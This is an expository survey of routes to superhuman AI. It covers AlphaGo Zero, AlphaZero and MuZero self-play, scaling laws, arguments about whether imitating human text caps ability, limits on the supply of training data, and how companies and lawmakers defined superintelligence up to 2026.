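Suppose that in some position the network gives moves A, B and C probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. Before choosing, the program runs 1,600 simulations. Each simulation follows one line of play, using the rules of Go to update the board, until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined. The network evaluates this position, and the search includes the evaluation in the average for every move that led there. At each step the simulation takes the move with the highest value of

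Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N)

where Q is the move's average evaluation so far, P is the probability from the network, N is the number of earlier simulations that tried the move, and c is a constant that controls how much the search explores. Suppose c is 1 and the search has tried A 80 times, B 15 times and C 5 times, with average evaluations of 0.1, 0.3 and −0.2. The formula gives about 0.17 for A, 0.49 for B and −0.03 for C. The next simulation therefore tries B, although the network gave A twice the probability.

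By the end, the search might have tried A 400 times, B 1,120 times and C 80 times, or 25%, 70% and 5% of the total. These proportions are usually a better guide than the network's first probabilities, because the search has examined what happens after each move. For the first 30 moves of a training game, the program chooses at random, using these proportions as probabilities, so that the games differ. After that, it plays the move the search tried most often.

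When the game is over, the program works out the winner from the rules. Every position in the game then becomes a training example with two targets, the search proportions and the final result. Training adjusts the weights to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

together with a small penalty on large weights. Here z is the result, v is the network's prediction of it, π is the proportion of visits to each move, and p is the network's probability for that move. If the player won and the network had predicted 0.2, the first term is 0.64. The second term is 1.09 in this example, and would fall to 0.75 if the network's probabilities matched the search exactly. After training, the network is more likely to suggest B immediately. The next search then starts from better suggestions, so it tends to find still better moves, which become the next targets.

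The search thus replaces the human experts whose moves AlphaGo first learned to copy. Training also draws on information beyond the network's own predictions, because the rules determine exactly which position follows each move and who has won at the end.

In the first run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. After 36 hours it overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, and at the end of the run it beat that version 100 games to 0. In a second run, the developers trained a larger network for about 40 days and 29 million games. This network won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals.

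Search remained essential after training. On the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four, the full program scored 5,185. The same network without search scored 3,055, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Fan Hui.

### Human games compared with self-play

Silver and colleagues also tested whether human games or self-play produced the better player. They trained a second network of the same design to predict moves in games from KGS, an online Go server, and compared it with the self-play network on professional games that neither had trained on.

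| Training | Professional moves predicted correctly | Error in predicting who won (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Human games, 3 days | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Self-play, 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Self-play, larger network, 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The network trained on human games was better at predicting human moves, but the self-play network played better, overtaking it within the first 24 hours of training and finishing well ahead. Silver and colleagues conclude that the self-play network may have learned a strategy "qualitatively different to human play". They also write that the human-trained network was better at predicting who won professional games, but the errors they list are lower for the self-play network.

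This comparison shows that a network that imitates human players better can still play worse. It does not show that human examples are harmful, because the human-trained network had no self-play training after learning to imitate. AlphaGo Master comes closer to testing the two together, since it started from human games and used the same learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero. It lost heavily to the 40-day version of AlphaGo Zero, but it also used handcrafted features, so the starting point may not explain the whole gap. Master was still far stronger than any human, so starting from human games had not confined it to the human level.

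The human games on KGS were also mostly by amateurs. A network trained only on games between the best professionals might have played better, although it would have had fewer games to learn from.

AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of what people know about Go, including several standard corner sequences, and eventually chose some previously unknown corner sequences over the standard ones. Human beginners soon learn about ladders, which are capturing chases that can cross the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training.

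### AlphaZero and MuZero

AlphaZero applied almost the same procedure to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. It dropped a shortcut that relied on the symmetry of Go, which chess lacks because pawns move only forward. For chess, it played 44 million training games in nine hours, according to the 2017 preprint by Silver and colleagues. A person who played ten games a day for 60 years would play about 220,000, so AlphaZero played about 200 times as many. Nine hours understates the computing involved, because 5,000 specialised chips were generating the games. One chip would have needed about five years.

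The full results appeared a year later in Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. In 1,000 games of chess against Stockfish, a champion program, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, whereas the preprint's match had allowed one minute per move. AlphaZero also won when Stockfish had a strong library of prepared openings. It won 91.2% of its shogi games against the champion program Elmo and 61% of its Go games against a version of AlphaGo Zero.

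AlphaZero beat Stockfish while examining about 60,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million. Its network was better at picking out the moves worth examining.

*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, describes AlphaZero as the first program to show that a game-playing method could be both general and strong. However, only the training method is general. The developers trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network can't play Go. AlphaZero is therefore evidence that one method can produce many narrow experts, which is still some way from producing a single system that is superhuman at nearly everything.

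AlphaZero used the rules of the game to look ahead. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, which had to learn a substitute for the rules. One part of its network converts what the program observes into an internal state. Another takes this state and a possible action, and predicts the next state and any immediate reward. A third predicts the best move and the eventual result from each state. The program uses these predictions to search several moves ahead without using the rules.

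Training requires only that the internal state lead to accurate predictions of rewards, good moves and results. The state does not have to depict the board, and the network can ignore details that don't affect those predictions. For board games, MuZero learns from the final result, as AlphaZero does. For video games, which can last a long time and give points along the way, it uses a form of temporal-difference learning. It learns to predict the sum of the next few rewards plus the search's estimate of the rewards after that, with later rewards counting for less.

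MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. It also set a new record on a standard set of 57 Atari video games, with a median score about 20 times that of human testers. In Go, its learned model was good enough for MuZero to keep up with AlphaZero, which had the true rules, even when searches were about 100 times longer than in training. Longer searches helped little in the Atari games, and Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that errors in the learned model may be the reason.

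### What the games made easy

These programs show that a machine can reach superhuman performance in a demanding intellectual task without any human examples. The computer scientist Satinder Singh concluded in a commentary on AlphaGo Zero, quoted in Axios's *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017), that reinforcement learning can produce far stronger systems than methods that depend on human expertise. The match results support this for Go. Whether it holds for other tasks depends on how far they share the features that made self-play work so well.

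In Go and chess, the developers knew the rules, so the program could calculate the exact consequence of every move. It could easily play millions of games, losing did no damage, and the winner was never in doubt. Managers choosing a company's strategy have none of these advantages. They can't replay the same year with a different plan, and at the end of the year they may still disagree about whether the plan worked.

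Self-play also supplies an opponent of the right strength. A beginner who loses every game to a champion learns little, but a program that plays a copy of itself always has an equal opponent that improves at the same rate. Silver and colleagues say that their approach applies most directly to games in which one side's gain is the other's loss and both players can see the whole position. The search for a new drug, for example, has no obvious equivalent of such an opponent, because the difficulty of the problem does not adjust to the researcher's skill.

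MuZero removes one of these conditions, since it does not need the rules to plan. But it still needs a game it can play repeatedly and a reliable score. Its record-setting Atari run used 20 billion frames per game, or more than ten years of continuous play at normal speed. Another version used a hundredth of that, about 39 days of play, and had a median score around seven times the human one. That is still much more practice than a person needs to become good at a video game.

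Anders Sandberg of Oxford University raised a different objection. He told AFP (2017) that DeepMind had shown that software could become an expert in various fields, but not that it could become generally intelligent, and that the clever ideas that improved AlphaGo Zero had come from people. The AlphaGo Zero paper supports his second point, since people devised two changes that made the program stronger. Using a newer type of network added over 600 Elo points, and merging AlphaGo's two networks into one added about another 600.

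### The Bitter Lesson

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, drew a much broader conclusion from 70 years of AI research, that "general methods that leverage computation" work best in the end, by a large margin. Researchers tend to plan as if the computation available to them were fixed, which makes building in human knowledge one of the few ways to improve a system. This helps for a while, but computation keeps getting cheaper, and a general method that can use more of it soon does better. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computation a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, or nearly 60-fold every ten years.

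The general methods Sutton means are search and learning, and his examples come from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* retells the chess example as a defeat of approaches based on human knowledge by massive search on special hardware. The example is not entirely clear-cut, because Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, evaluated positions using features that people had designed by hand, as did its successors for two decades. AlphaZero is a better example because it won without hand-designed features.

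*The Bitter Lesson* argues mainly against building researchers' knowledge into a system's design, though people often cite it in support of learning from experience. Language models also fit its argument, even though their data comes from people, because they acquire their knowledge through a general learning method and a great deal of computation. Someone can therefore accept the essay in full and still believe that human data is enough for superintelligence.

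The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that successful systems still relied on human ingenuity, but in a different place. His example was the convolutional network, which researchers designed to recognise an object wherever it appears in an image, so it does not have to learn this from data. AlphaGo Zero used this kind of network, which suits Go particularly well because a pattern of stones works in much the same way anywhere on the board. AlphaZero weakens the objection somewhat, because it used the same design for chess and shogi, which it suits less well, and still beat the specialised programs. People still had to invent the network and the search, but could reuse them for each game.

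The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that methods that rely on scale have kept succeeding and asks which problems this is true for. These methods work on problems that resemble search and learning closely enough, but no one has established the limits of that set. Past successes can't show those limits, because most came on problems that turned out to suit the methods.

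### Reward is enough

In *Reward Is Enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton hypothesised that perception, language, social skills and the other abilities associated with intelligence can all be understood as serving a single purpose, maximising reward in a complex environment. One of their examples is a squirrel that seeks only to avoid hunger. To do this well, it must recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and keep other squirrels from stealing them, but it doesn't need a separate goal for memory. Similarly, AlphaZero learned openings and long-term sacrifices although its only reward was for the result of the game.

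The Legg–Hutter measure defines intelligence as success at earning reward. *Reward Is Enough* also predicts that a sufficiently powerful reinforcement learner in a rich enough environment would develop general intelligence in practice.

Peter Vamplew and colleagues objected in *Scalar Reward Is Not Enough* (2022) that a single number represents conflicting goals poorly. A developer who wants a system to be both fast and safe has to decide in advance how much safety to give up for each second saved, and if that choice is wrong, the system will pursue the wrong balance very effectively. They recommend giving the system a separate reward for each goal. Defenders of a single reward can answer that any agent still has to choose one action, so it must weigh its goals against each other somehow.

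There are also tasks that ordinary rewards can't express. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), David Abel and colleagues, including Singh and Precup, considered rewards that depend only on the current situation and action. Suppose an agent on a grid may move in any of four directions but must always keep to the same one. No reward of this kind makes all four directions equally good and every mixture of them worse, because whether a step to the left is allowed depends on the steps before it. A developer could solve this particular problem by including the agent's earlier direction in the description of the situation.

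Neither objection concerns how much experience an agent would need, and *Reward Is Enough* offers no guarantee about that. The hypothesis could be true and still be of little use to developers. AlphaZero played 44 million games to master chess, with a clear result after each one. A system that learned medicine only from whether its patients recovered could not treat that many people, and its early patients would receive treatments chosen almost at random, as AlphaZero's first moves were.

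## Language models and whether imitation has a ceiling, 2018 to 2024

Self-play needs exact rules and a clear winner. Most intellectual work has neither, but it does have a written record. No program can calculate who won an argument about history, but people have written down many such arguments, along with proofs, recipes, computer code and laboratory reports. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) argues that language is worth studying because it can express the vast majority of reasoning tasks and because the world's text provides plenty of training data.

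Developers could also use text to train one network for many tasks, whereas AlphaZero needed a separate network for each game. GPT-3, the OpenAI model described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), could learn a task from 10 to 100 examples in its context window, without changing its weights. It had 175 billion weights, or parameters, compared with about 100 million for OpenAI's first GPT model in 2018. Larger models were much better at learning from examples this way.

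### Scaling laws

Kaplan and colleagues trained language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. If a model had enough data, its loss followed a simple formula:

L(N) = (N₀/N)^0.076

Here N is the number of parameters and N₀ is a constant. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), which lowers it by about 5%. The loss fell similarly with more data (exponent 0.095) and more computation (exponent 0.050). Ten times the computation therefore lowers the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss would take about a million times the computation. The shape of the network mattered far less. Companies could now use small, cheap models to estimate a large model's loss before paying to train it.

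Kaplan and colleagues recommended that a developer with ten times the computation make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and concluded that size and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They tested this with Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used about as much computation as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a test covering many academic subjects, more than 7 percentage points above Gopher.

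Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula with a floor:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

D is the number of training tokens, and A, B, α and β are constants. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as it trains on more text. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because text is partly random. After "She filled the kettle and made a pot of", for example, even a perfect predictor couldn't be sure whether the next word was "tea" or "coffee". E therefore limits how well any model can predict human text, which is different from limiting the model to human ability.

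Kaplan and colleagues had speculated about an earlier limit. Their formulas contradicted each other at roughly a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, and they suggested that a model of that size might have extracted "all of the reliable information available in natural language data". They warned that the numbers could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The formulas conflicted because they expected efficient training to need little extra data, an expectation that the Chinchilla results largely undermined.

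Scaling laws remain useful for planning, but they predict loss rather than practical ability. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, treats them as local fits to experiments, with slopes that can change from one range to another. Developers exceed the Chinchilla recipe of about 20 tokens per parameter when they want a model that is cheap to run. Meta trained the smallest LLaMA-3 model on about 1,900 tokens per parameter, according to *Agentic Large Language Models*.

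In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 showed that a bigger pretraining run does not guarantee a more useful model. In Transformer's article *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of the research group Epoch AI said he thinks OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. Epoch estimates that its successor, GPT-5, used less pretraining computation, whereas earlier GPT models had each been about 100 times larger than the one before.

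### The ceiling argument

The ceiling argument holds that a model trained to predict human text cannot become more capable than the people who wrote it. It can be set out as follows:

1. Pretraining rewards a model only for predicting what people wrote.
2. When people write something worse than the best possible answer, a model that predicts the best answer is penalised.
3. A model that already predicts people well therefore gains nothing from being better at their tasks than they are.
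4. So training on human text cannot take a model beyond human ability.

The misprinted equation 17 × 24 = 418 illustrates the second step. A model that computes the correct answer, 408, and therefore gives 418 a probability of 0.05 has a loss of 3.0 on that token, while a model that gives the misprint a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11.

One version of the argument puts the ceiling at the level of the typical writer. Another, which AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* sets out to refute, puts it at the level of the smartest writer. The second version allows for a model that is excellent at everything people do well, but not for one that far exceeds them.

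### Prediction can be harder than writing

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. One of his examples is a text that lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. A person can easily write an entry by choosing 89 and 97 and multiplying them to get 8,633, but a model that has read only "8,633" has to factor it to predict what comes next. Yudkowsky does not expect GPT models to manage this for large primes, though doing so would lower their loss.

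Predicting the results section of a scientific paper is a more practical example. The researchers ran an experiment and wrote down what happened, but the model has to forecast the result from the description of the method. Being more capable than a person can also help a model predict that person's mistakes. To predict that a particular pupil will wrongly answer 418, it helps to know both the right answer and the kinds of errors that pupil tends to make. Yudkowsky compares such a predictor to an actress who can play a character's errors without being equally prone to them.

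This refutes the third step of the ceiling argument. A model can predict text better than any person could and still reduce its loss by becoming more capable. However, the examples do not show that real networks will become that capable. In the comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, one reader saw no reason to think that a network of realistic size, with a realistic amount of data, could predict so well. Another disputed Yudkowsky's claim that the task is harder than being a human, arguing that brains also try to predict what their senses will detect, a task that also has no upper limit. Yudkowsky replied that he meant only to reject the argument that imitating human text cannot produce abilities beyond those of humans.

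The incentive to become superhuman may also be weak. Suppose one token in 100,000 reports an experimental result, and a model with exceptional scientific ability could raise the probability of that token from 0.1 to 0.5. This would reduce the loss by 1.6 on each such token, but by only 0.000016 averaged over all tokens. Training might first reward many ordinary improvements, such as better guesses about a writer's style.

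A model that predicts text well doesn't necessarily give good answers. If it recognises a text as the work of a beginner, the best prediction is a beginner's mistake, even if the model could do better. Developers have to get the better answer another way, such as by fine-tuning the model.

One commenter on Yudkowsky's post raised another objection, attributing it to Yann LeCun. When a model writes at length, it must continue its own text, which differs slightly from the human text it learned from. If it wrongly writes that a chess queen has been captured, it may treat this as true and make further errors. Another commenter replied that people make similar mistakes and then correct them. In 2023, ChatGPT often failed to correct its mistakes, even when users asked it to check its moves. Whether models can learn to correct themselves is a separate question from whether human text limits what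 they can learn.

### Averaging out errors

A model can also outperform the people it learned from by averaging out their errors. Suppose five advisers answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are, which has a probability of

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.683

If five advisers are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 68% of the time. With 101 such advisers, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. But if all five learned from the same faulty textbook and get the same questions wrong, the majority is right only 60% of the time.

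A model trained on the advisers' answers learns how common each answer is. If three of the five say yes, it gives "yes" a probability of 0.6. Its output also depends on the temperature, τ, which controls how random its choices are. Sampling software usually raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 1, this model outputs "yes" 60% of the time. At 0.5 it does so 69% of the time, and at 0.1 about 98%, so a low temperature works much like a majority vote.

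Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Transcendence* that if every teacher is equally likely to answer each question, a perfect imitator sampled at a temperature of 1 cannot beat its best teacher, because its expected score is the average of the teachers' scores. At a low temperature, it can beat all of them if their most common answers are good enough.

They tested this by training small language models on human chess games from the website Lichess. Each model saw only games between players below a certain rating, and learned to predict the next character in the written record of moves. The models never saw a board or the rules. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels of difficulty, and lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

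At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The improvement for the first model is large, since a player rated 1450 would be expected to score about 93% against one rated 1000, counting a draw as half a win. Lowering that model's temperature from 1 to 0.001 made it choose Stockfish's preferred move 30% of the time instead of 23%. Its estimated chance of winning rose by only about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they make a serious blunder, and that different players blunder in different ways.

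The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its training games were not varied enough. In common positions, the players in this set chose a narrower range of moves than those in the lower-rated sets. A 1000-rated player may resemble a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500-rated player may not resemble a 2000-rated player who does. With only three rating limits, the experiment can't firmly establish this explanation, but it does show that averaging can fail well below expert level.

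### Combining the knowledge of specialists

A third way past the ceiling is to learn from many specialists. Few people master both cryptography and international law, but one model can learn from experts in both. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, using simulated experts who wrote about fictional people and places. Because the facts were invented, the model could not have learned them in pretraining.

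In one experiment, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts and had false beliefs about the rest. A model trained on the writing of enough of these experts answered almost perfectly, as long as they wrote mainly about subjects they knew. This condition matters because people on the internet also write confidently about subjects they know little about. A language model can learn to give more weight to people who know a subject only if they write about it more, or if something else in the text distinguishes them.

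Another experiment tested whether a model could combine facts that no single expert knew. For example, one expert might know that Mira was born in Veldt and another that the currency of Veldt is the tal, so neither could name the currency of Mira's birthplace. The model answered such questions correctly 34% of the time, compared with 20% for a simple guessing method. When it could write out the intermediate step (here, Veldt), it was right more than 60% of the time. Combining facts was possible but much harder than recalling them, and the model first needed many examples of two-step facts that individual experts did know.

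### Which of these could produce new knowledge

Selecting the right specialist to imitate produces no knowledge new to humanity, because someone already knew the answer. It could still produce a system that matches a good specialist in every field, which would count as superintelligent under some definitions.

Averaging chooses among answers that people already give. It can make a model more reliable than any of those people, and a series of good choices can add up to a chess game that none of them could have played. But Zhang and colleagues state that their results are not evidence that a model can find "novel solutions that a human expert would be incapable of devising". Averaging can even suppress knowledge, because if one scientist is right and a hundred share a mistake, a model at low temperature will probably repeat the mistake.

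Combining published facts can produce new knowledge. If one laboratory has found that a protein causes a disease, and another has found that a certain drug blocks that protein, a model could be the first to suggest the drug as a treatment.

Prediction has the widest scope, because a model that had learned to forecast experiments accurately could forecast some that nobody has run. But this works only if existing text contains enough information to determine the result. Another hypothesized limit is an abstraction barrier, which would prevent systems trained mainly on human concepts from forming fundamentally new ones.

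### The supply of text

Even if human text places no ceiling on ability, its supply is limited. Under Chinchilla's rule, a hundredfold increase in computation calls for about ten times as much text. In 2022, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch predicted that developers would use up high-quality text by 2024. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) revised this estimate, putting the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It gave an 80% chance that models would use all of it between 2026 and 2032.

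The date moved mainly because of two findings by other researchers. Carefully filtered web pages were at least as useful for training as books and scientific papers, which made the stock of good text about five times larger. Models could also train on the same text several times without much harm, which multiplied the effective stock by another two to five.

Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the largest training sets in 2024 contained about 10 trillion tokens, and that training sets had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, they would reach the stock of 300 trillion tokens in just under four years, consistent with the paper's central estimate of 2028. The stock grows by at most about 10% a year, so even a large error in its estimated size changes the date by only a few years. If the stock were twice as large, developers would reach the limit about ten months later. Training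 small models on extra text, as Meta did with LLaMA-3, would bring the date forward. In 2026, Genewein and colleagues still cite the 2024 estimate and expect high-quality text to run out later this decade.

Progress would not stop on that date. Developers could keep making models larger without adding text, and Villalobos and colleagues calculate that this could be equivalent to up to a further hundredfold increase in computation before the gains level off. Images and video would add data, although how much useful knowledge they contain is uncertain. Private messages are another large source, but legal problems and competing platforms' reluctance to share them make large-scale use unlikely.

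In a December 2024 talk, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever said that pretraining as then practised would end because computation was growing while the supply of human text was not. He said the world had reached "peak data". OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* disputes this framing, partly because models increasingly use private and task-specific data. The two positions are partly compatible, because Sutskever was referring to the public text that developers use for pretraining, and a model can draw on a company's private records while it works without adding them to that text.

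### Training on a model's own output

Models can write unlimited amounts of text, but training on that text can make them worse. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed this in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained a language model on Wikipedia articles, used its output to train the next model, and repeated the process. Rare content disappeared first, and later models produced repetitive nonsense. In a *Nature* commentary cited in *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (2025), Emily Wenger wrote that AI "produces gibberish when trained on too much AI-generated data".

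Rare content disappears because every sample leaves something out. Suppose 1% of the documents a model generates mention a particular fact, and the next model trains on 100 of them. There is a 37% chance that none of the 100 mentions the fact. In that case, the next model can't learn it, and neither can any model trained only on that model's output. Larger samples slow this process. A low temperature speeds it up because it removes unusual truths along with unusual errors.

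The experiment by Shumailov and colleagues is most relevant to developers who replace human text with unfiltered model output. When the researchers kept 10% of the original text in each round of training, the models deteriorated much less. Developers can do the same, since they still have the human text they collected earlier.

A system that trains on its own output can add new information, not just preserve old information. AlphaGo Zero trained only on its own games and improved because its search and the rules of Go kept correcting the network. Synthetic data (training data that a model or other program produces) can help a language model for similar reasons, if more computation produces better answers or an outside check rejects bad ones.

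If a model tries a calculation 1,000 times and is right in 250 of them, a program can check the answers and keep only the correct attempts for training. An imperfect check still helps. If it also accepts 5% of the 750 wrong answers, about 38 get through, and 87% of the remaining examples are correct instead of 25%. But the model can learn to make the errors that the check misses.

Synthetic text can also make existing knowledge easier to learn. When Abreu and colleagues added reworded versions of single facts to the training data, the model's score on questions that combined two experts' knowledge rose from 34% to 37%. The rewording added no facts, so it could not supply knowledge the experts lacked.

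In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues wrote that synthetic data had reliably improved models only in fairly narrow domains such as mathematics and coding, where programs can check many of the answers. Genewein and colleagues think more capable models might produce good data in other fields through accurate simulations, search and interactive environments, but they leave open whether the risk of degeneration will persist. A model can write a hundred drafts of a history essay and choose the one it rates highest, but if it shares its sources' errors, it may choose the draft that repeats them most convincingly.

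## Definitions since 2023

Philosophers and forecasters could leave "far more capable" vague in their definitions. Since 2023, companies have announced superintelligence as a goal and politicians have proposed restricting it, so it matters more whether anyone could tell when a system is superintelligent.

### Levels of AGI

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, proposed a scheme called Levels of AGI, which rates a system's performance and its generality separately. There are five levels of performance:

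- Emerging: equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better
- Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults
- Expert: at least the 90th percentile
- Exceptional: at least the 99th percentile
- Superhuman: better than everyone

The percentiles cover only people who have the relevant skill, so the scheme compares a system's French with that of French speakers. A general system must reach its level on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks. Artificial superintelligence is a general system at the Superhuman level. AlphaFold and AlphaZero are Superhuman but narrow, while AlphaGo is only Exceptional. In September 2023, ChatGPT and its rivals were general but only Emerging.

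The scheme sets no minimum margin, so a system that narrowly beat the best person at each task would qualify, whereas Good and Bostrom wanted a large gap. Morris and colleagues do not require physical skills, although these would make a system more general. They do require the ability to learn new skills, because developers cannot prepare a system in advance for every possible use. They also rate a system by what it could do, whether or not anyone has deployed it, because the law or public opposition may prevent people from using a capable system.

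*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) adds a statistical margin. For each family of tasks, it divides the machine's average lead over a group of experts by the standard error of that lead, and suggests counting a result of 2 or more as superhuman. Suppose the machine averages 82% and the experts 80% over 100 tasks, and the gap has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across tasks. The standard error is 10/√100, or 1 point, so a lead of 2 points is enough. With 10,000 tasks, a lead of 0.2 points is enough, because the standard error falls to 0.1 points. The test can therefore show that a lead is real without showing that it is large. The scale also requires accelerating self-improvement and near-perfect scores for coordination and embodiment, which would exclude a system that cannot act through a body, however well it reasons.

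### The companies' definitions

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) defined superintelligence as future AI "dramatically more capable than even AGI". The company thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. This definition is only as clear as that of AGI, which has varied. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites press reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to count AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profit. Profit is a poor measure of ability, because competition could keep the price of a very capable system low.

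In 2024, OpenAI introduced five levels of progress, ending with AI that can do the work of an organisation. Fortune (2024) pointed out that the list did not include superintelligence, although OpenAI had described it as more intelligent than all humans put together.

OpenAI gave a new definition of superintelligence in April 2026, in a policy document it announced on the page *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). The Decoder reports that the document defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform the smartest humans even when those humans are helped by AI. *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (Goldman, 2026) leaves out the help from AI, which makes the standard much easier to meet.

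OpenAI's latest statement, *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), proposes limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". This makes superintelligence a matter of degree, since a system can become more capable after it qualifies. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, thinks the proposal amounts to having no limits and says that OpenAI refers to perplexity as a standard for measuring progress. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. It is normally e raised to the power of the model's average prediction loss, so a loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of about 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens. A regulator would still need some way to convert perplexity into a comparison with people.

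In July 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, in which he promised everyone an AI that would help them pursue their own goals. He did not specify in the letter how capable it would be, but he told investors the same day that by superintelligence Meta meant AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, has since warned of superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field" (quoted in Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). Like Chalmers's mouse comparison, "1000x" has no exact meaning without a scale.

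Microsoft's definition allows a narrow system to be a superintelligence, whereas Genewein and colleagues exclude AlphaFold for being narrow. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (November 2025), by Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, describes advanced systems that serve people, work within limits and tend to specialise in one domain, such as medical diagnosis. "Humanist" also covers how a system behaves and whom it serves, which earlier definitions left out, so a system that became uncontrollable would no longer qualify as a humanist superintelligence, however capable it was.

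### Definitions in politics and law

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe. It described superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", which is close to Yudkowsky's definition.

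A ban with this definition would be hard to enforce, because nobody could be sure a system met it until the system existed. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, sets a lower threshold. It covers AI that can work autonomously for long periods towards broad objectives, that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains, and that could modify itself in ways that escape human control. It also covers systems that someone could easily modify to have these characteristics. Because a system can meet this definition without exceeding human performance, many researchers would call such a system AGI.

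In September 2026, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an order by President Trump replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". As Giella explains, the order applies the new name to everything that federal law already calls AI, meaning any machine-based system, including a spam filter, that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. California ordered its agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Ted Lieu, a California member of Congress, said Congress would reserve the new term for language models that had reached or come close to the "high bar of super intelligence".

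| Definition | Tasks | Comparison group | Margin | Does physical work count? | Does a collective of machines count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, 2023 | Most of a wide range, including learning new skills | Every skilled adult | Any | Not required | Not stated |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Not stated | AGI | "Dramatically more capable" | Not stated | Not stated |
| *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, 2025 | All families tested | Groups of experts | Statistically significant | Embodiment required | Not stated |
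| Meta, 2025 | "Every way" | Human intelligence | Any | Not stated | Not stated |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, 2025 | Most domains | Humans | None, since matching is enough | Not required | Not stated |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Essentially all cognitive tasks | All humans | Significant | No | Not stated |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Can be a single domain | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
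| OpenAI, April 2026 | Not stated | The smartest humans, with AI to help them | Any | Not stated | Not stated |
| US order, September 2026 | Predictions, recommendations or decisions | None | None | Not required | Not stated |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Not stated | People | A matter of degree | Not stated | Not stated |
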